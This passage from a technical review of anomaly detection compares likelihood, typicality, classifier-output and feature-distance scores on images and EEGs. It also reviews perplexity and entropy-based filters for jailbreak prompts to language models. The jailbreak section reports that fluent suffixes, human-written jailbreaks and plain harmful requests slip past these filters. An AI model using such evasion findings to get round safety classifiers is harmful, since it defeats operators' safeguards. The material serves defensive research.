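| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| House numbers → faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Faces → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| Faces → house numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

The new test came first on five pairs and was 0.003 behind likelihood on the sixth. Typicality did worse than likelihood on four of the six, because it also flags normal images that are simple. With the model of faces, the file-size score had an AUROC of only 0.077, which means that the model usually improved on PNG by more for a house number than for a face. Kim and Yoon got 0.800 for a compression score on the same pair with a different flow, so the method's success depends on implementation details. In the WAIC ensemble, the five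 models' log-likelihoods differed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones.

Density of states scored only 0.432 at distinguishing faces from CIFAR-10 images, although Morningstar and colleagues had reported 0.976. Differences in image resizing may explain part of the gap. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to match CIFAR-10, and they cite an experiment with another detector in which reversing the direction of resizing lowered the AUROC from 0.999 to 0.502. Enlarging small images blurs them, and a detector can then succeed by recognising the blur.

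The latent-space test also detects many kinds of image corruption. Across 19 artificial types applied to CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. It did worst on changes in contrast, at 0.60. It also wrongly flags normal photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow leaves visible traces of those backgrounds in the noise.

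### Tests on brain recordings

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested the same four methods on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They trained a flow on two-second segments from a collection of EEGs from more than 2,300 hospital patients. They then altered new recordings to mimic mistakes that can happen in a clinic, such as using the wrong sampling rate or plugging electrodes into the wrong sockets. They used three versions of each of five kinds of alteration, for a total of 15 tests.

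Averaged over the 15 tests, the AUROC was 0.52 for likelihood, 0.69 for typicality, 0.71 for density of states and 0.90 for the latent-space test, which scored highest in all 15. When a filter removed all but the slowest brain waves, typicality scored 0.975, but likelihood scored 0.016 because the smoothed signal was easier to predict than a normal one. When the researchers swapped just two of the 19 channels, however, typicality scored 0.521 and density of states 0.543, both little better than guessing, while the latent-space test scored 0.754.

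The latent-space test thus has the best record among scores that use only a generative model and normal data, though it did not perform best in every comparison. On a second collection of EEGs, density of states narrowly outperformed it for recordings with a different reference electrode and for those with the strongest smoothing. The researchers who designed the test also ran both comparisons, and neither included Kim and Yoon's similarity score.

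## Can a classifier's outputs or features reveal an unfamiliar input?

The scores in the last section all need a generative model, but an operator worried about unfamiliar images is usually already running a classifier. A classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers called features. It uses the features to compute one number per label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers have built detectors that use the features, the logits or the probabilities. Most need no retraining and little computation beyond the classifier's ordinary run.

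### Uncertainty about the label

Suppose the classifier has K labels and gives image x the logits f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(y|x) = e^(f_y(x)) / Σ e^(f_i(x))

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = max p(y|x)

A detector flags images for which this is low. Minus its logarithm is the surprisal of the most probable label.

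Another score is the entropy of the predicted labels. If U is the uniform distribution, which gives every label a probability of 1/K, then

H(p) = log₂ K − D(p||U)

This holds because D(p||U) is the average of log₂ [p(y)/(1/K)], which equals log₂ K + log₂ p(y), and the average of log₂ p(y) is −H(p). For a prediction with the same four probabilities as the healthy request log, this gives 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 bits. An alarm for high entropy therefore flags predictions that are close to uniform. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the entropy is also the average surprisal of the true label. It measures how hard the label is to guess, not how improbable the image is.

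Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 4 to every logit leaves them unchanged, so both scores ignore the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses it, called the energy:

E(x) = −ln Σ e^(f_i(x))

High energy indicates an anomaly. In one example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a maximum probability of 1.0 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of maximum probability reduced the average miss rate from 51% to 33% when the detector flagged 5% of familiar images. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell slightly for house numbers.

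Liu and colleagues describe energy as aligned with the density of the inputs. Under a density proportional to e^(−E(x)), energy is the surprisal in nats, up to a constant. But the classifier's training does not fit that density. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy by that amount but leaves the usual training loss, the surprisal of the correct label, unchanged. Training often lowers the energy of familiar images as a side effect, but the loss does not require unfamiliar images to have higher energy.

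### Distance between features

In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed fitting a simple density model to the features instead. Each class gets a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_c, and all classes share a covariance matrix C, which records how the features vary together within a class. If an image has features z, its squared Mahalanobis distance from class c is

d_c² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

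The detector flags an image if even the nearest class is far away. With one feature, the squared distance is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. With m features, the Gaussian gives

−ln p(z|c) = ½ d_c² + ½ ln[(2π)ᵐ det C]

The last term is the same for every image and class, so the squared distance is twice the surprisal of the features in nats, minus a constant. A single feature three standard deviations from its mean has a squared distance of 9, so its surprisal is 4.5 nats (6.5 bits) higher than at the mean.

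Real features often do not follow these Gaussians. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the overall size of an image's features varies far more than the fitted model predicts. In networks where the method works badly, images with small features get small distances whether or not they are familiar. Black and other single-colour images tend to produce small features, so they can pass as normal, much as a uniform grey image did with Glow.

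To remedy this, Müller and Hein divide each feature list by its Euclidean length before fitting the Gaussians. With one network, this reduced the miss rate on NINCO, a hand-checked collection of unfamiliar photographs, from 58% to 31%. The same network failed on 10 of 17 kinds of artificial image before the change and on none after it.

A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance also fits one Gaussian to all classes together and subtracts the squared distance under that Gaussian. This is a likelihood ratio with a background model, applied to features instead of pixels.

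### Dogs that look like cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment of this kind can solve the underlying problem, because these methods don't measure whether an image comes from a different distribution, which is what an operator wants to know. Softmax, entropy and energy measure whether the label is uncertain, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether the features are far from those seen in training.

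They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training didn't require the classifier to learn what separates dogs from cats, because that would not have helped it tell cats from trucks. No score computed from the features can separate two kinds of image whose features have the same distribution, just as surprisal can't detect D requests that turn into Cs.

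To find out how much of this happens in larger classifiers, Li and colleagues ran an oracle experiment on four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

1. Compute the features of ImageNet photographs and of photographs from an unfamiliar collection.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, using the correct answers.
3. Measure its AUROC on photographs held out from its training.

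No real detector has those answers, so Li and colleagues treat the oracle's remaining error as error that no feature-based detector can remove. The oracle still made errors on the harder collections. Even with a very large network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, its AUROC was below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, whose images belong to none of the 1,000 classes. But the oracle can draw only flat boundaries, and a curved boundary might separate some of the images it confuses, so "irreducible" is too strong a word for this error.

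Much of the remaining error came from features that carry no information about the anomalies. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, this time on the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, and kept however many directions gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a type of network common in recent work, it closed nearly all the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

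Irrelevant directions do so much harm because chance variation in them can swamp the difference between anomalies and normal data. Suppose the two groups differ in only one feature, by three standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.97 with that feature alone, but about 0.56 after adding 999 independent features that are distributed the same way in both groups.

An operator cannot simply keep the useful directions, because which ones are useful depends on the anomalies. Keeping only the 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images made the same detector worse at finding photographs of textures and of plants.

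Scores based on label uncertainty fail in two ways. A classifier may have good reason to be uncertain about a familiar image, such as an ImageNet photograph that shows objects from several classes. These scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also label an unfamiliar image confidently. Pictures of striped textures, which match no ImageNet class, had almost the same distribution of scores as ordinary ImageNet photographs.

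### Ensembles and training on outliers

The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction equals the average entropy of the individual models' predictions plus a term for disagreement between the models. If one model is certain of "cat" and another is certain of "dog", the average prediction has 1 bit of entropy, all of it from disagreement. If both models give each label a probability of 1/2, the entropy is again 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement. The disagreement term is also the Bayesian surprise that someone who weighted the models equally would expect from learning the true label.

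Disagreement between models discounts images that are ambiguous to every model, so it looks like a better sign of an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as the training data grow, because more data leave less doubt about which model is right. If the models were trained on unlimited photographs of airplanes, dogs and trucks, they would agree about every image, including images of anything else. In Li and colleagues' experiment, detection did get worse as the training set grew.

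Training on examples of anomalies works only if they resemble the anomalies that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra "other" class. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters or mice. Another method trains the classifier to give uncertain predictions on a large collection of outliers. This improved detection on most collections but lowered accuracy on familiar kinds of object by more than 10% when the photographs came from other collections or had been artificially corrupted.

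### The best density model is not always the best detector

Li and colleagues extend the argument to density models with a one-dimensional example. Normal data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and an adjustable mean μ, and the score is surprisal under that model.

The best density model has μ = 0, which matches the normal data exactly. Its surprisal rises in both directions from 0, so it flags unusually low values as well as high ones, although nearly all the anomalies are high. Its AUROC is 0.855. If we move μ far to the left, surprisal increases with the value, as the likelihood ratio does, and the AUROC approaches 0.921, the highest possible. It already reaches 0.921 to three decimal places at μ = −3, even though the relative entropy from the normal data to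 that model is 6.5 bits. As μ decreases further, the relative entropy grows without limit, but the AUROC does not fall.

The badly fitted model does better only because its error happens to suit these anomalies. If the anomalies had a mean of −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the accurate model would still score 0.855. An accurate density model is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who does not know which side the anomalies will fall on.

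The conflict also appears with real features. Li and colleagues started with the Gaussians that Mahalanobis distance uses, fitted to an ImageNet classifier's features, and gradually replaced the covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The fit to ImageNet got worse at every step, while detection of ImageNet-OOD improved.

### Flagging likely errors

Many operators want to withhold predictions that are probably wrong, and do not need to know where an image came from. Label uncertainty is a sensible thing for them to measure.

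Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 scores on 56 ImageNet classifiers that had the same architecture but different training. They also measured how well three of the scores separated misclassified ImageNet photographs from correctly classified ones. The average AUROC was 0.848 for maximum softmax probability, 0.632 for distance to the nearest training features, and 0.500 (the same as guessing) for GRAM, a score built from feature statistics in many layers.

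The ranking changed when the task was to separate unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones. Softmax scored only 0.677, while GRAM scored 0.897. Softmax's low score is a weakness if the operator wants to discover new kinds of object, but it does not matter if a person will check both kinds of image anyway.

The purpose also affects how to read a language result from Li and colleagues. They tested a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another on sentence pairs from image captions, which were not in its training data. Scores based on label uncertainty missed about 95% of the pairs. But the captions pose the same task with the same three possible answers, so the model may have answered most of them correctly, in which case an alarm would have been a nuisance. Li and colleagues say that operators often want a model to cope with such changes instead of reporting them.

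The dogs are a harder case because a classifier can confidently label a dog as a cat, and its softmax probability then doesn't reveal the error. Label uncertainty reveals an error only when the classifier has learned enough to give the wrong label a lower probability.

### Results on current benchmarks

No score is best for every classifier. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, the pairing of score and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy, had the best average rank across their 56 classifiers. But in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), SCALE had an average AUROC of 0.711 with a vision transformer, while plain softmax had 0.825.

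*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. It identifies 655 validation photographs that have an ImageNet label but show something outside all 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. The table compares miss rates on this test with Müller and Hein's averages for 44 classifiers on five standard collections. Each detector is set to flag 5% of familiar images, so a detector that guessed at random would miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

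| Score | 44 classifiers, standard collections | EVA02-L classifier, Fi-ImageNet-1k | DINOv3-7B features, Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised | 34.9% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, normalised | 38.9% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

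DINOv3-7B is a 6.7-billion-parameter network trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images. Its 64.4% miss rate was the lowest among all combinations of eight classifiers and 21 scores. Other collections were much easier. With EVA02-L, the best score missed 1.2% of a set of plant photographs and 16.9% of NINCO. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of the 21 scores for each collection after seeing the results.

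The study also tested models that compare images with text. The detector is given the names of the 1,000 familiar classes and a second list of unfamiliar things, and it flags an image if the familiar names account for too little of the image's total similarity to all the names. When a language model wrote the second list by naming 20 close relatives of each class, the best miss rate was 51%. When the second list contained the correct names of the anomalies, the miss rate fell to 6%. The model's features could therefore distinguish nearly all of these images from the familiar classes, but only when the detector was given the anomalies' names.

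### Activations inside language models

Engineers have begun to apply the same distances to the internal activations of other large models. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter that flags a prompt whose features are far from those of both the safe and the unsafe prompts in the filter's training data. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance in the last layer of robot-control models to detect when a task is going wrong.

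Published comparisons on language models are less encouraging, though the models are small. In *AP-OOD* (2026), Mahalanobis distance on a model with 160 million parameters had an average AUROC of 0.678 across five kinds of unfamiliar text. The average surprisal of the text's words scored 0.776, and a method that learns to combine the features of individual words scored 0.867.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) found that differences in text length can account for much of a detector's apparent success. One score's AUROC for separating spam from ordinary text messages fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when Saghir compared messages of similar length.

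Saghir then tested a distance score on nine features that summarise how a model's activations change from layer to layer. With ordinary tweets as the reference, the score had an AUROC of 0.444 for detecting hateful tweets of similar length, so it tended to rank them as more normal than ordinary tweets. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features contained some information about the difference.

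The explanation resembles that of the narrow Gaussian in the discussion of Glow. A group's average squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of its centre plus a term for its spread. Suppose nine independent features each have a variance of 1 in normal data, so the average squared distance is 9. If an unfamiliar group has a standard deviation of 0.9 in each feature and its centre is one unit away, its average is 9 × 0.81 + 1 = 8.29. Its members are therefore closer to the reference on average, even though its centre is farther away. Saghir found this pattern in the hateful tweets, which had a more distant centre but a smaller spread.

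Reversing the score would not work in general, because on spam the same distance ranked messages in the intended direction, with an AUROC of 0.742.

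## Can surprisal pick out unusual prompts to a language model?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate the surprisal of a prompt, the text a user sends to the model. Since 2023, researchers have used surprisal to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse.

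### Perplexity

The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token in nats. For a text of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)]

When surprisal is measured in bits, perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which average 2.25 bits, so the perplexity is 2^2.25, or about 4.8. A model that gave N tokens equal probability at every step would have a perplexity of N, so this message was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among five equally likely tokens.

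Averaging surprisal over a long prompt can hide a short strange passage. Suppose 190 tokens of a 200-token prompt have a surprisal of 3 bits each, and the other ten, which are consecutive, have 13 bits each. The average is 3.5 bits, so the strange passage raises the perplexity only from 8 to 11.3. A windowed filter scores each block of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. If the strange passage fills one block, that block has a perplexity of 2¹³, or 8,192. If the passage straddles two blocks equally, each averages 8 bits and the highest perplexity is 256.

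### The first filters

The first perplexity filters responded to an attack that adds a machine-generated suffix to a harmful request. The early suffixes looked like gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 such prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, which corresponds to an average surprisal of about 10 bits per token.

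They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some of these had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of the high-scoring prompts were single words or short phrases, especially ones containing foreign words, mathematics, code or misspellings. A reply such as "continue" makes sense in a conversation, but a filter that scores it alone has no earlier text to predict it from.

The attacks were long, because each consisted of a whole request and a suffix, while many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It scored 94.2% on F2, against 87.2% for the best threshold on perplexity alone. F2 combines recall (the share of attacks flagged) with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and gives recall more weight. The classifier flagged 355 of the 359 machine-generated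 attacks in the test set but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text. Alon and Kamfonas cautioned that they had used only GPT-2 and the default version of the attack, and that their ordinary prompts did not reflect the full range of real use.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters, one that scored the whole prompt and one that scored ten-token windows. They set each threshold at the highest score of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without adversarial suffixes, so that all of those requests passed. The filters caught at least 99% of the attacks with suffixes. On average, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions and the windowed filter 8.9% (from 2.5% to 16%, depending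 on the model that computed the probabilities). Because attacks are rare, most alerts at such rates would be false. Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed" and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

Jain and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade the filters. These almost always passed the global filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and attacks with low perplexity were much less effective. They thought better attack methods might change this, and later methods produced suffixes that were both fluent and effective.

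### A running total of entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change in the entropy of the model's next-token predictions partway through a prompt. Entropy depends only on the prediction, while surprisal also depends on which token appears. A fluent adversarial suffix may contain no token with a very high surprisal and still leave the model less certain than usual about each next token.

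The detector works as follows:

1. Compute the entropy at every token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before each user's message.
2. Find the median of these entropies and their typical distance from it. For the distance, take the median absolute deviation and multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it match the standard deviation for Gaussian data.
3. For each token of the user's message, subtract the median from the entropy and divide by the typical distance. Call the result Z.
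4. Run Page's CUSUM with Z as the score, and raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose the median is 2 bits, the typical distance is 1 bit and the threshold is 5. If seven tokens have entropies of 2.5, 1, 2, 3.5, 3, 4 and 3.5 bits, the running totals are 0.5, 0, 0, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 6. The alarm comes at the seventh token, when the total first exceeds 5. Since the total was last 0 at the third token, the detector estimates that the suffix began at the fourth.

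CUSUM's optimality results do not apply here, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge, because Z is not the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and successive tokens depend on each other. Z also averages about 0 when a message resembles the system prompt, so the total has no steady tendency to return to 0 and can wander upward in a long harmless message.

#### The matched benchmark

For each of six models, Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 adversarial prompts from five families of attack. They then chose 1,012 harmless prompts, half from a multilingual set of questions and half from a set of instructions, to match the perplexity distribution of three families of fluent attack. Global perplexity had an AUROC near 0.5 by design, so the comparison shows what other scores add when perplexity is useless, not how well perplexity would work on ordinary traffic.

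The table also gives F1, which weights precision and recall equally. Half of the prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67.

| Model | Global perplexity, AUROC | Best windowed score, AUROC | Entropy CUSUM, AUROC | Best windowed score, F1 | Entropy CUSUM, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
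| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The gain was largest on the two LLaMA models and negligible on Vicuna-7B. All six models are open models from 2023 and 2024, and the results may not apply to current ones.

Most of the gain came from keeping a running total (CUSUM), not from using entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, CUSUM had an F1 of 0.87 with surprisal and 0.82 with entropy. Without accumulation, the highest single-token surprisal scored 0.73 and the highest single-token entropy 0.70. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still preferred entropy because they could take its baseline from the system prompt.

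Length may also contribute. The researchers matched the prompts by perplexity but not by length, and the highest value of a running total can rise but never fall as a prompt continues. Adding 0.5 to every Z makes the total rise steadily even in a message that matches the baseline, so longer messages get higher scores. This change improved F1 on all six models. Subtracting 0.5 makes the total fall in ordinary text, as it does in a standard CUSUM. This lowered F1 on nearly all the models, and on both Vicuna models F1 fell below the best windowed score. These results would make sense if the attacks were longer than the harmless prompts. Comparing prompts of equal length would show whether length contributes.

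#### Where the alarms occurred

On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts the detector flagged were attacks that it flagged inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were harmless prompts. Together with the F1 of 0.82, these shares imply that the detector caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. That false-positive rate is far too high for a filter that rejects prompts outright.

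For windowed scores, between 17% and 46% of the flagged prompts were attacks with alarms only inside the suffix. Many other alarms came from windows that overlapped the start of the suffix. But this comparison favours a running total, because a running total takes time to build up and the suffix comes at the end of the prompt, so a late alarm will almost always fall inside it.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested the detector on attack families they had not used to set the threshold. Its average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the best windowed score. Part of the fall is due to class imbalance, because each test compared one family of 100 to 312 attacks with all 1,012 harmless prompts. With 200 attacks, a detector that caught 84% of them and flagged 22% of harmless prompts would have an F1 of only about 0.57. But the same imbalance affected the windowed scores, so the detector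 had lost its advantage over them.

### Harmless prompts with high perplexity

A small spelling mistake can raise perplexity more than a reversal of meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three examples, scored with GPT-2:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

Changing "good" to "bad" adds 0.8 bits per token, while the extra letter adds 2.9 bits. The misspelled sentence's perplexity is above the threshold of about 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas, who also used GPT-2.

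Multilingual and technical prompts cause the same problem on a larger scale. In a separate experiment, Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept 724 attacks fixed and chose harmless prompts with increasingly high perplexity. When the harmless prompts matched the fluent attacks in perplexity, a filter with 15-token windows had an AUROC of 0.81. When the target perplexities were three times as high, its AUROC fell to 0.67, and the threshold with the best F1 flagged 99% of harmless prompts. The entropy detector's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90, probably because text can be hard to predict throughout without containing a lasting change. But Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose a new threshold for each condition, so the experiment does not show what would happen if an operator's traffic changed and the threshold stayed the same.

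Perplexity also varies widely among documents. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) examined adversarial documents aimed at systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. In one collection, clean documents had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1, while adversarial ones clustered around 12.2. Perplexity distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.548, little better than guessing. In another collection, flagging low perplexity instead would have penalised the most reliable legitimate passages.

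### Low surprisal and memorised text

Training lowers the surprisal a model gives to its training texts, so unusually low surprisal on a text can mean that the model was trained on it. Researchers use this to look for contamination, where test questions have leaked into a model's training data. A contaminated model can do well on the test by reproducing memorized answers instead of solving the problems.

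Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, created contamination deliberately. Sela fine-tuned three small models, with 70 million to 410 million parameters, on school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming problems. Some problems appeared once, five times or ten times in the training data, and others did not appear at all. Sela then compared three ways to tell them apart:

- Perplexity, with low values as the sign of contamination.
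- Min-k% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of the 20% of tokens that the model found least likely. High values suggest that the model has seen even the unusual parts of the text.
- Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD), which generates 50 answers to a problem and counts how many nearly match the model's most likely answer.

The largest model was tested in 27 combinations of dataset, training method and number of repetitions. Perplexity was more than 55% accurate in 26 of them, Min-k% Prob in 25 and CDD in only seven. CDD works only when the model has memorised an answer so well that it keeps producing nearly the same text, but a problem's surprisal can fall long before then.

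The results for a single repetition, which Sela considers the most realistic case, depended heavily on the training method. For school mathematics, perplexity was 58% accurate when the number of trained parameters was about 0.2% of the model's total, 75% when it was about 6%, and 100% when training changed all the model's parameters. Across the three datasets, accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

The lowest of these figures are weak evidence. Each method used its best threshold, which makes even a useless score look slightly informative. A continuous score unrelated to contamination would average about 54% accuracy with 100 contaminated and 100 clean problems, and about 57% with 32 of each, as in the programming test. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Sela added the test problems during fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, so each had far more influence than it would in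 a large model's original training data.

Low surprisal can also mean only that a text is easy to predict. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, correct for this by subtracting a multiple λ of the prediction's entropy from the surprisal of each token:

score = average of (surprisal − λ × entropy)

A low score suggests that the text was in the training data. Suppose two texts both have an average surprisal of 2 bits, but the model's predictions had an average entropy of 2 bits for the first and 4 bits for the second. With λ = 1, their scores are 0 and −2. The first text is about as surprising as we would expect from the entropy of the predictions. The second is suspicious because the predictions were spread over many tokens, yet the model still gave high probabilities to the ones that appeared. With λ = 1, each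 token's contribution to the score is the logarithmic form of Good's surprise index.

If a model has memorised a text perfectly, surprisal and entropy are both close to 0, so the score is too. With λ = 1, an unfamiliar text would also score about 0 if the model's probabilities were accurate. A smaller λ gives the unfamiliar text a positive score, which distinguishes it from the memorised one. Ke and colleagues report that their method, which also counts only the first occurrence of each token, improved average AUROC by up to 3.5%.

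It is hard to show that a model trained on a particular text, even with tests that use much more compute. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. They applied one of the strongest known tests to models with up to a billion parameters, and its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Low perplexity is therefore a reason to investigate a text's history, but it does not prove that the text was in the training data.

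### A first stage before a safety classifier

The entropy detector adds almost no computation because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. A safety classifier such as LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a safety policy, takes about half a second per prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore tested the detector as a gate that sends only suspicious prompts to the classifier and treats the rest as safe.

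The test stream contained 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks with suffixes. At the threshold with the best F1, the gate avoided 22% of calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 17% of calls to the second. Higher thresholds avoided 42% and 34%, with the same F1 to two decimal places. For the first version, this avoided 7,301 calls and saved about 67 minutes of computing time. Precision rose from 0.77 to 0.81, but recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82, so about 20 more attacks got through. The best windowed filters avoided 18% and 14% of calls at similar F1.

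This gate can make the system less safe, because the classifier never runs on prompts that the gate passes. The attacks in the stream all had optimised suffixes, which the detector is designed to find. A harmful request in plain English might cause no change in entropy and so bypass a classifier that would have caught it. An operator could avoid this by sending every prompt to the classifier and using the entropy alarm as extra evidence, but that would give up the savings. The detector also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

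### Unusual and harmful prompts

A prompt's surprisal depends on how well a model can predict its wording, so it doesn't measure whether the prompt is harmful, which depends on what someone could do with the answer. A harmless question in Finnish about repairing an old tractor may have high perplexity, while a request for help with fraud may have low perplexity because it consists entirely of common words in a common order.

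Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity-style filter on 100 fluent jailbreaks whose harmful intent lay in their meaning. Across six models and five thresholds, the filter flagged none of them in 3,000 trials. Because the trials reused the same 100 prompts, they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different attacks would be, but they agree with the 2023 finding that filtering caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

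Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that unusualness can still be a good guide to harm if the detector measures it in the right features. They use three text-embedding models to convert prompts into features that represent meaning, then compare each new prompt with about 40,000 safe ones. Their detector needs no harmful examples. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, it caught 95% of the harmful texts while flagging 2.0% of the safe ones. The best competing method flagged 75.2% of the safe ones.

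But the safe texts in these tests came from the researchers' own collection of instructions and questions, while the harmful ones came from each benchmark. A detector could therefore score well on OffensEval by recognising tweets, whether or not they were offensive. Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer false refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. This suggests that their detector does more than recognise the source of a text. A stricter test would take the harmful and harmless texts from the same source. Saghir's distance score, which used different features, failed such a test on hateful tweets.

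## Can surprise identify anomalies without an assumption about them?

Bishop's rule, typicality tests and Mahalanobis distance need only normal data, so an operator can set them up without describing any anomalies. But each has missed some anomalies badly. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue that even a perfect model of normal data would not settle which inputs are anomalous, because a density depends on the coordinates used to record the data.

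### The same readings in other coordinates

Suppose a healthy sensor gives readings x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. A reading of 0.1 has density 0.2 and a reading of 0.9 has density 1.8, so Bishop's rule ranks 0.1 as the more anomalous. Now suppose the engineers store u = x² instead. This loses no information, because anyone can recover x by taking the square root. But the density changes:

p(u) = p(x) / |du/dx|

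The density falls where the new coordinate spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Here du/dx is 2x, so the new density is 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, and Bishop's rule can no longer rank the two readings. If the engineers store x⁴ instead, the original order reverses.

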